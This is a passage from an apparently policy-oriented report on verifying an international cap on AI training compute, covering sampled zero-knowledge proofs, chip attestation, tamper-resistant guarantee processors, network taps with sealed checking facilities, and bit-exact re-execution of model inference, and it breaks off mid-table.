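6. The prover repeats the chosen steps from saved weights. It then proves that the values match the published hashes and the network record, and that the chosen results are correct.

The prover has to keep the weights for any step that the verifier might choose, or be able to recreate them exactly. For Llama 3.1 405B, one copy takes about 810 GB, so storing a copy for each of the last 100 steps takes about 81 TB.

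The proofs cover the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, so the prover does not have to replace its model with a whole-number version. But the usual shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which combines rows and columns with random numbers, does not work here, because chips round after each addition and the combined sums would disagree even if the prover were honest. The proof instead recalculates randomly chosen entries of each result, rounding as the chip does. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 4,605 random checks will miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. For one step of Llama 3.1 405B, sampling reduces the proof from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations to 2.6 × 10¹³.

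The design uses three types of proof. A genesis proof comes first. The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset, and the prover carries out one complete training step on them and proves it, which ties the private specification to a computation that really runs. In-training step proofs then cover the samples that the verifier chooses. The third type, the ex-ante attestation, enforces a limit that the prover announced at the start. Each step proof adds the new operations to a running count and shows that the count is still within the limit:

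F(t) = F(t − 1) + F(step), with F(t) ≤ 10²⁴

For example, a dense model with 100 billion parameters that processes 10 million tokens per step uses 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per step, so it would reach the cap after about 167,000 steps. In the basic version, the running count is public, so the verifier would learn the total and could calculate the operations per step. The design also allows proofs that a value is below a bound. These could hide the count, but the number of steps would remain public.

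### Catching an undercount

A state could secretly exceed the cap only by training a bigger model than it declared, using more data or taking more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each of these is easy to detect. Wider layers would change the shape of the Merkle tree, so the prover would fail as soon as it had to open one of the starting weights. Extra layers would produce hashed values that did not fit the declared specification. Extra steps would cause extra traffic between servers, which the network taps would count.

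Extra data takes a few more checks. If the prover trains on α times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the inputs expose it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to catch a doubling of the data 99 per cent of the time, while catching a 10 per cent increase as reliably takes 49. Checking compute alone would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 per run. Checking that the prover followed the whole specification costs more:

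| What the prover must prove | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one proof | Number in a typical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

This audit would cost about $326,000, or a third of one per cent of a $100 million training run.

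### How far the estimates can be trusted

All these figures are projections for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the prover's training costs to rise by 2 to 10 per cent, mostly because training has to be deterministic. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, determinism slowed training by 1.6 per cent for short texts and 8.2 per cent for longer ones. Large runs often split single matrix multiplications between chips as well. Existing deterministic methods for combining the results lose 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth between chips, so these runs would need new software. To estimate proving times, they assumed a speed of a million equations per second per GPU, which they say may be optimistic.

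They put their overhead about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate, but that estimate is for a proof of every operation, while theirs relies on sampling, which gives a weaker guarantee. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps will miss all the false ones about once in 23,000 attempts. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same checks have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. One false step could be enough for a serious cheat, because the prover could use it to swap in the weights of a model it had trained elsewhere. Proving 1,000 whole steps would cost about $14 million, and the audit in the table includes only ten such proofs.

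The estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on progress with 13 open problems, three of which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider critical. The riskiest is proving backpropagation in zero knowledge, because nobody has yet done it for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The team would count a proof for a model with a million parameters as success, and would have to redesign the protocol if that were impossible. The second is making the backward pass of attention deterministic, which currently adds 23 to 82 per cent to its running time. The third is matching the bytes on the network cables with the values inside the model, which is difficult because Nvidia's software for moving data between chips has no stable public format.

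Hardware faults are less central to the plan but could cause serious trouble between rival states. Chips occasionally make errors without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Each error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so an honest state could fail a check because of one, and a cheating state could blame faulty chips.

The design also covers only the initial training of dense models on one site, which leaves out much of current practice. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which weights each token uses, so the specification cannot fix the computation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at a task, so the dataset does not exist when the prover makes its commitment. DeepSeek-R1 used both techniques. Training across several data centres adds another problem, because different organisations may control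 the links between them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can extend the design to all of these cases without starting again. They suggest beginning with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can score each answer.

### What belongs in the total

The basic design does not establish where the starting weights came from. A state could train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, commit to the result as the starting weights of a "new" run and train it for another 9 × 10²³. Both runs would pass, although together they would have used almost twice the cap.

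A treaty could prevent this by accepting only starting weights that are random in a way the verifier can check, or that have the same hash as the final weights of a declared run. In the second case, the declared run's compute would count toward the new run's total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of the starting weights' origin as a future addition. Parallel runs would need a similar rule, because a developer can train several copies of a model on different data and then average their weights.

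A compute limit is harder to apply to existing models. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 38 times the permitted compute. A limit that counted past training would forbid any further training of that model, but a limit that ignored past training would let states start from the strongest model they could obtain.

Distillation makes the question harder still. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter for each token, and an 8-billion-parameter model then trains on them.

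| What the treaty counts | Total operations | Within the cap of 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² | Yes |
| Training the student and writing the text | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | No |

A proof could enforce any of these rules if the verifier knew where the text came from, but a Merkle root of the dataset does not show who wrote the text. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover trace a random sample of its data to a public collection, an outside supplier or the program that generated it. They warn that it may be hard to make sure those sources are genuine.

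A state could also exceed the cap by splitting hidden computation between sites, for example with 6 × 10²³ operations in a declared data centre and another 6 × 10²³ at a secret one. Neither part would exceed the cap alone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall limit.

### Compute as a measure of capability

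Governments would limit compute because they worry about what models can do, so a cap is useful only while compute tracks capability. Shavit wrote in 2023 that training compute had proved to be an indicator of capability, but that nobody could reliably predict a model's particular abilities from it. Wasil and colleagues accept that no single measure is perfect and favour counting operations because this gives a relatively simple threshold. Compute also has a practical advantage, since large computing sites, as Baker and colleagues point out, are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms take up very little.

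A compute cap limits capability less as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, holding capability steady would require cutting a treaty's cap from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP within three years. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need two years to reach the original cap but only 27 days to reach the lower one.

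Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot hold off a given AI capability forever by limiting compute. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread. Limits on chip production and on large experiments with new algorithms might give governments more time, but would have serious drawbacks.

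Shavit suggests rules that combine compute with other measures. For example, a treaty might bar a model with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on programming from scoring above a set level on a particular test. Such a rule would track capability more closely than a compute cap alone, but the verifier would have to test the secret model as well as measure how much training it received.

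## Can AI chips vouch for what they ran?

Nobody can yet prove mathematically that a large training run stayed under a limit, but a state could instead have its chips record what they ran. Some AI chips can already sign a report of the software they have loaded, which a verifier in another country can check by its signature. This process, called attestation, slows the chip by only a few per cent, whereas FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computing as the work they cover. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is valid whatever machine produced it, an attestation is only as reliable as the chip, the company that made it and the people who control the building it is in. Today's reports also don't show how many operations were used to train a model.

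### How a chip signs a report

Attestation depends on digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can produce one. On Nvidia's H100, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the process starts with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. In outline, it works like this:

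1. At the factory, the maker builds a private key into the chip and certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) has an approved signature. If not, it refuses to load the firmware. This check is secure boot.
3. The chip hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
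4. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the hashes.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.

The random number stops the prover from reusing an old report. The report shows which software the chip started with, but verifying a treaty would also require that software to stay in control. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to ensure or check this. A firmware update could make secure boot impossible to turn off, or a hardware counter could record every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also send requests at random times and require an answer before the prover would have time to swap the approved firmware back in.

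### What current chips can attest

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which runs a program in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Google, Britain's Graphcore and China's Huawei among the AI chip designers that have built or announced some version of confidential computing.

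According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, these features can give a verifier evidence that nobody has altered the code on the chips, that the expected model has been loaded and that both are running in an encrypted environment. That evidence would be enough to check a rule that a machine may serve only approved models, as long as the verifier trusts the hardware.

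In tests published in 2025 as *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that protected mode on H100s reduced the throughput of language models by only 4 to 8 per cent, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs.

A bigger problem is that large models need many chips. Holding the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eleven H100s with 80 GB each, and training it took thousands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In May 2026, the workshop report still considered confidential computing generally unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

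Ansari notes that the H100 has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari thinks they might be good enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, but considers them the weakest kind of meter against a determined cheat.

### Certificates for whole workloads

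A list of loaded software doesn't tell the verifier whether a machine trained a model or served one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose workload certificates, which approved system software would produce for every job:

1. **Label.** The prover declares whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. **Check.** The system software examines the code and the movement of data to see whether the label is right. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, which produces a recognisable pattern of traffic.
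3. **Sign.** The chip signs a certificate that ties the result to the model, data and code that produced it. The certificate can identify them by their hashes.
4. **Test.** The verifier's tests then run on the logged material inside a protected environment or a sealed facility, which releases only the result.

The second step is the hardest. A cheat could hide the weights of a forbidden model in output that looks like ordinary text, so the software can't assume that whatever enters the cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model. Baker and colleagues list this check among the open research problems. They say developers have already released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software.

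A cheat could also mix compliant chips with chips that lack the certificate software, and pass work to the latter, which keep no record. To prevent this, the compliant chips would have to check one another's credentials before exchanging data.

The prover might also produce an honest certificate for a forbidden run and then delete it. To guard against this, each chip could keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates it issues. A prover who handed over 411 certificates from a chip that had issued 412 would then have to explain the difference. A verifier could also add up the computing time on all the certificates and compare it with the time the site had available, but this test is coarse for a cap as low as 10²⁴ operations. At half speed, a run of that size takes about 560,000 chip-hours, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Even if certificates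 accounted for 99 per cent of those hours, the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run.

### Adding a second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the checking to a separate device. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip is in a sealed enclosure with a simpler computer called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, record it and sign statements about it.

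The processors can also combine their records. Suppose 1,000 of them each count 8 × 10²⁰ operations for the same training run. Together they could sign a statement that the run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the total of 8 × 10²³. They could also certify that a particular set of chips had never been used for a run above the cap, which a proof about a single run cannot show.

If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the private key and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Whether a treaty needs this depends on what the state has promised. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that enclosures that only show signs of tampering are enough to verify past work, because a state that fears exposure won't risk opening many of them. A guarantee about future work has to hold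 even if the state no longer minds being caught, so the chip must become useless when someone opens the enclosure.

Chips that disable themselves could also help with hidden data centres, which proofs and certificates can't find. If a chip can't do forbidden work anywhere, the verifier has less need to know where it is. But this works only for chips that have the disabling mechanism, and it lets whoever controls that mechanism switch off another country's computers. In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, a group of states could control the rules, and chips that missed a regular update, perhaps every three months, would stop working.

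Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the servers' ordinary processors | Outside developers can write it | Relies on security features already in the hardware |
| New firmware for existing chips | Harder to replace than software | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and auditors can't easily check it |
| A device added to existing servers | Works with chips already in use | Easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip |
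| Circuits built into new chips | Best security and access to data | Takes years and can't be added to existing chips |

The added device could replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne think companies other than the chip's manufacturer may be able to build it. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls the path of the data, so the verifier doesn't have to trust what happens inside the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of retrofitted flexHEG in less than two years.

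Building the circuits into new chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation is no longer useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. On that estimate, a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish the transition between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

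Even this estimate may be optimistic if the cap is low. It leaves out old chips once they can no longer compete at the frontier, but a small cluster of them could exceed the cap within weeks. The two states would have to retrofit those chips, retire them, or monitor them for as long as they worked.

### Whose key is it?

The workshop report points out that confidential computing requires trust in the company that designed the chip, the company that made it, and the way they manage the keys. For most advanced AI chips the designer is American. A government that could compel the designer to misuse its keys could have it certify a machine that isn't a genuine chip, or sign firmware that gives false reports. The verifier would see a valid signature in both cases. Who has to worry about this depends on where the chips are and who designed them:

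| Data centre | Chip designer | What the verifier fears | What the prover fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia | The US government gets Nvidia to sign false reports | Ordinary flaws that leak secrets |
| China | Nvidia | Chinese engineers extract keys from the chips | Hidden functions that spy on the chips or disable them |
| China | Huawei | The Chinese government gets Huawei to sign false reports | Ordinary flaws that leak secrets |

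An agreement between the two countries would probably involve all three cases. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with instruments built by one side. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust.

Baker and colleagues suggest transferring firmware approval from the manufacturer to the verifier by revoking the manufacturer's keys. The verifier also needs to know which hashes are correct without relying on the designer's list. The two sides could work out the correct hashes together by simulating a proper start-up in a protected environment, but they would need some other reason to trust that environment.

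Even an honest manufacturer can make insecure chips. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Hardware security has also improved. For example, publicly known ways to bypass secure boot no longer work on an up-to-date iPhone.

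A state that hosts the chips has physical access to them for years. A rival state might take the servers apart, which cloud customers usually assume their provider won't do. In 2025 several research teams showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat the leading trusted execution environments. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main thing to protect, because anyone who extracts it can make false reports that look genuine.

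Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

### Looking inside the silicon

A verifier could try to detect altered chips by examining their circuits. Laboratories can already remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. This destroys the chip, so inspectors would examine only a random sample. A sample of 300 would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching a change made to 1 per cent of a large shipment. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million.

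Sampling does not help if the flaw is in the original design, so the verifier also has to check the design for anything hidden. That means understanding a design with tens of billions of transistors that the company regards as a trade secret. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the greatest risk of hidden circuits in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the part of the chip that handles security, which would be much easier if manufacturers put those functions in a separate block. Nvidia's chips instead use a broader-purpose processor for these functions.

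In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for protecting chips from design to fabrication and found that none is sufficient alone. They recommend combining several, concentrating on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm, and having neutral organisations carry out the checks. These organisations would need access to the designs, so the companies and their governments would have to agree to this.

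### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator mentioned calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

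Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either, and should not have them. The regulator published no technical evidence for its allegation, and Nvidia had no accepted way to prove that its chips lacked these features.

The disputed functions are among those researchers want for verification. One, location checking, needs no special sensor. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. American politicians have wanted location checking to catch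 smugglers, and a treaty could use it to confirm that chips remained in declared data centres. Beijing would see it as a way for a rival to track China's computers.

Remote shutdown is harder to accept. Ansari considers the main objection political, because whoever can shut the chips down has leverage over every country that uses them. Requiring several governments to consent would spread that power, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Nvidia's position is another obstacle, since building in the necessary circuits would require the manufacturer's help.

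### Seals, open designs and other evidence

Supporters of hardware checks reply that a treaty doesn't need unbreakable chips. Ansari argues for the standard used in nuclear inspections, where equipment must show signs of tampering but need not withstand every attack. Inspectors could open a random sample of enclosures and monitor the rest with cameras. A state might get into one enclosure without leaving a trace, but to hide a large training run it would have to do the same with hundreds or thousands.

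How well this works depends on how good the seals are, which has to be tested by experiment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing. The testbed has racks of H100 servers and a government-funded team that tries to defeat the verification methods. This team has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

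Open designs would address the fear of backdoors more directly. Petrie and colleagues want the entire flexHEG design made public, and recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that holds keys and checks firmware. Experts from both countries could study the same plans, but they would still have to confirm that the factory had followed them. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier must check that the open component controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

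Software can also be open and small. Baker and colleagues note that some programs for isolating workloads from one another have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in the Linux operating system. It may be possible to prove mathematically that programs this short do what their designers intended. Such proofs can't rule out a hidden circuit in the hardware, but they would remove many ordinary bugs.

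The most convincing reply is that attestation doesn't have to be the only check. Baker and colleagues would combine it with network taps, power sensors, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They include it because signed records from inside the chip can be more precise than anything measured from outside. The workshop report concludes that such records are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise does not rely on signing keys or tamper-evident seals as the only defence.

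In a combined system, a prover that forged a certificate would also have to make its network traffic and electricity use match that certificate. This is much harder than stealing a key, as long as the other instruments don't depend on the same chips or manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their network taps so that the two states would not have to share a trusted processor.

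## Can verification work without a chip that both sides trust?

Verification can in principle work without a jointly trusted chip if each side uses its own computers to check the other's. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap to work this way. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a sealed facility for checking the recorded traffic. Like a nuclear information barrier, the system takes in secret data and releases only an agreed result. Both sides would still have to trust some of the same parts, but these are simple optical components that contain no chips. Cankaya and colleagues had not tested their device in hardware when they published the design in 2026.

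### One request from start to finish

Suppose an official in the prover's country asks an AI model a question and gets a 120-token reply. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway that contains devices from both sides.

1. The question arrives encrypted. A server at the edge of the site decrypts it and sends it through the gateway to the AI servers.
2. The reply comes back through the gateway in small packets of data. The gateway overwrites any part of a packet's header that the sender could have filled in freely. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which leaves fewer places to hide a message.
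3. The verifier's tap hashes the contents of the packets in groups of, say, 150. If each packet holds one token, the first hash covers this reply and the first 30 tokens of somebody else's.
4. Both sides receive the hash. The prover also stores the traffic, with an index of the requests that each hash covers.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks this hash in a random check. The prover puts both questions and both replies into the sealed facility, along with the model and a record of its settings.
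6. Computers in the facility confirm that the stored packets produce the recorded hash. They then run the model on the same questions and check that it gives the same replies.
7. The computers apply the agreed rule, such as whether the model is on an approved list. If they all reach the same result, it goes to both sides.

A prover that cannot produce data matching the hash has broken the agreement. If the model gives a different reply when rerun, the prover may have lied about the model or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the facility's computers disagree, the check produces no result and the two sides must investigate.

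Hashing the packets in groups helps protect the prover's secrets. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess most meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, and note that groups of 100 packets would solve the problem completely.

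The prover has to store a lot of data. A site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The data estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. The verifier would store only hashes, which would take up about 1.3 petabytes a year if each hash covered 150 packets.

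Taps at the edge of a site are meant to stop the prover from using the result of a forbidden training run, though they cannot stop the run itself. If the prover sends the new weights out through the gateway, the tap hashes them, and no declared work will account for the hashes. If the prover keeps the weights inside and secretly uses them to answer requests, the replies will not match those the facility gets when it runs the approved model.

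### How each side relies on its own devices

The tap belongs to the verifier but handles all the prover's traffic, so the prover needs to know that it sends out only hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the prover an exact copy of the tap's output. Since any set of packets has only one correct hash, the prover can compute the hashes itself and compare them with the copy. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues along both, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

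A dishonest tap might still hide information in the light signal or its timing. To prevent this, the prover's device converts the hashes it receives to electrical signals, then retransmits them as a new light signal on its own schedule. The prover could alter the hashes at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's tap for comparison.

The verifier also needs a way to send challenges into the sealed facility without getting anything back along the same fibre. The fibre has a laser at the verifier's end and a light sensor at the facility's end, so it has no equipment for sending a signal back. The prover can add splitters to check for return signals.

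If one side alone chose the random numbers that the gateway writes into packets, it could also use them to carry a message, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares the two digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. If either side chose its number at random, the result is random too.

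The sealed facility has at least three small groups of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their results match. A cheater would have to make all three produce the same wrong output to steal a secret or fake a passing result. The groups need different suppliers and software because a shared flaw could compromise all three.

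Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for either side to examine fully. The design in the system overview therefore pairs them with much simpler computers. A simple computer that one side trusts gives the powerful chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed result. A corrupted chip cannot copy an answer it never received, so its only practical way to pass the check is to do the calculation.

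Requiring all three groups to agree also gives each side a veto. If the prover expected to fail, it could make its own computers return a wrong result. The verifier would then have evidence of a fault but not of cheating. The overview proposes an agreed limit on faults, partly because a deliberate fault can also leak information to the verifier. It leaves open how an investigation would decide who was responsible.

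The system depends on information having no other way to leave the site. The overview calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables, the people who enter and the equipment they handle. Sensors would check for suspicious radio and sound signals, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts. Stopping hidden communication completely is probably impossible, so the goal for the main data centre is to keep it below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, although a short message could still get out.

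### Why the arithmetic has to match

Re-execution works best if an honest prover gets exactly the same numbers every time, but rounding makes a chip's results depend on the order in which it adds numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

These differences can look like random noise. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether they are random by running several families of language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with standard software. Repeated runs gave identical numbers as long as certain conditions stayed the same.

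| Condition | What happened when it changed |
|---|---|
| Individual GPU of the same model | No difference |
| Model of GPU | Different rounding |
| Version of Nvidia's CUDA software | None from 12.8 to 12.9, but differences of 1 to 5 per cent from 11.8 to 12.1 |
| Number of requests processed together | Usually a difference, which often disappeared when the model read long texts |
| Number of GPUs, each running different layers | No difference |

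The exceptions were a few models with heavily compressed weights. Their software let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, so the numbers changed from run to run. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that converts text into numbers for search. Repeated runs matched, but changing the number of texts processed together altered the results slightly.

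A prover could therefore make its inference repeatable by recording the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions and how the work was divided among chips. These rarely change while a model is running. It would also have to record how many requests each chip handled together, which is one number for each pass through the model.

The verifier would not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of the GPU on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. When it ran the attention calculations on a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million numbers matched those from the GPU. This matters to a state that does not trust Nvidia's hardware, but so far the program covers only inference on Nvidia GPUs, and only for models that use all their weights for every token.

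Re-execution also takes little enough computation to do often. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could re-run 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each in a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the GPU's rounding would raise the number of processors at least tenfold, to about 30 or more.

The verifier would need many more than 3,200 checks to catch a single theft of weights from a large site. A stolen file of one terabyte would be less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes that the example site sends out in a year. If each hash covered an equal share of that traffic, 3,200 checks would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of finding any of the file. About 3.8 million checks would raise the chance to 95 per cent. On Cankaya's figures, this would keep about 100 processors busy all year, which is still a small expense for a site with 100,000 GPUs.

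### Accepting small differences

Some checks, such as DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), accept small numerical differences, so they do not need identical arithmetic. In DiFR, the verifier runs the model over the finished reply in one pass, which is faster than regenerating it token by token, and tests whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. According to the system overview, this can show with high confidence whether the prover generated a reply as claimed. It can also detect that the prover stored the weights with fewer digits than declared.

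But any tolerance leaves the prover some freedom to hide information in its replies. Cankaya and colleagues draw on work by Rinberg and colleagues to estimate that a check of this kind limits the hidden information to about 0.1 bit per token. Without the check, each token could carry about 17 bits. Even with it, a site with 200,000 GPUs at full capacity produces 400 million tokens a second, so the prover could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact matching would remove this freedom, which is why Cankaya and colleagues treat reproducible arithmetic as the most urgent problem for their design.

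Exact matching can also expose extra work that the prover has hidden among declared requests, because the rounding depends on how many requests a chip processes together. Some newer software, including the software for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model, is designed to give the same result however many requests the chip processes at once. This makes re-execution easier, but the verifier can no longer tell from the output whether the prover left requests out of its records. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding still varies with the number of requests.

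### Can anyone freeze the software?

Exact matching requires tightly controlled software, because mathematical libraries, compilers and the programs that move data between chips can all affect rounding, and one unpredictable component is enough to prevent a match. Companies also update these programs often. A treaty that froze them would slow lawful work as much as forbidden work, and would give companies a reason to move their most important work to machines outside the system.

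For inference, this objection is weaker than it appears. The prover could keep updating its software if it recorded the versions and stored old copies for later checks. Cankaya's tests used ordinary software without special settings, so the prover would lose no speed. Even software that gives the same result regardless of how many requests it processes together may not be very slow. According to Cankaya, an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced a system's output by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for V4.

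Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor takes more upkeep. Cankaya had to catalogue which of Nvidia's routines handled each size of matrix, because the software selected them in no obvious pattern. Someone would have to update that catalogue for new chips and libraries. Two rival states would have to agree on each update, or any mismatch might start an argument about whose catalogue was wrong.

The objection is much stronger for training, because the backward pass often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable alternatives exist, and leading developers already prefer them for stability. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that existing methods for making communication between chips predictable can waste most of the bandwidth.

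Training is also harder to record than serving requests. When a model serves requests, a few hundred chips can form a self-contained group, and the tap at its edge captures the questions and replies. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, and most of this traffic never reaches the edge of the site. The verifier would need either a much larger perimeter or taps on the cables between servers. Those cables carry too much data to record in full, so the taps would have to sample it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these optical taps would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the price of the data centre.

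A run spread over several data centres would be even harder to verify. The verifier could require every hash of data leaving one site to match a hash of data arriving at another, but the two parties would also have to secure the links between sites.

### What the 2026 pilots are testing

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot is close to the design by Cankaya and colleagues, except that it accepts small numerical differences. Amodo's announcement describes the equipment but gives no measurements.

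The company has also tested a way to clear a machine's memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. If the machine returns them all correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model or a half-finished training run. The system overview estimates that clearing would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The first test apparently took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes uncleared. Keeping the drives outside the racks might cut the time to less than an hour.

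Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out the plan for its testbed of 16 H100s in two working servers at a research institute. The project is to test three kinds of claim over 18 months.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
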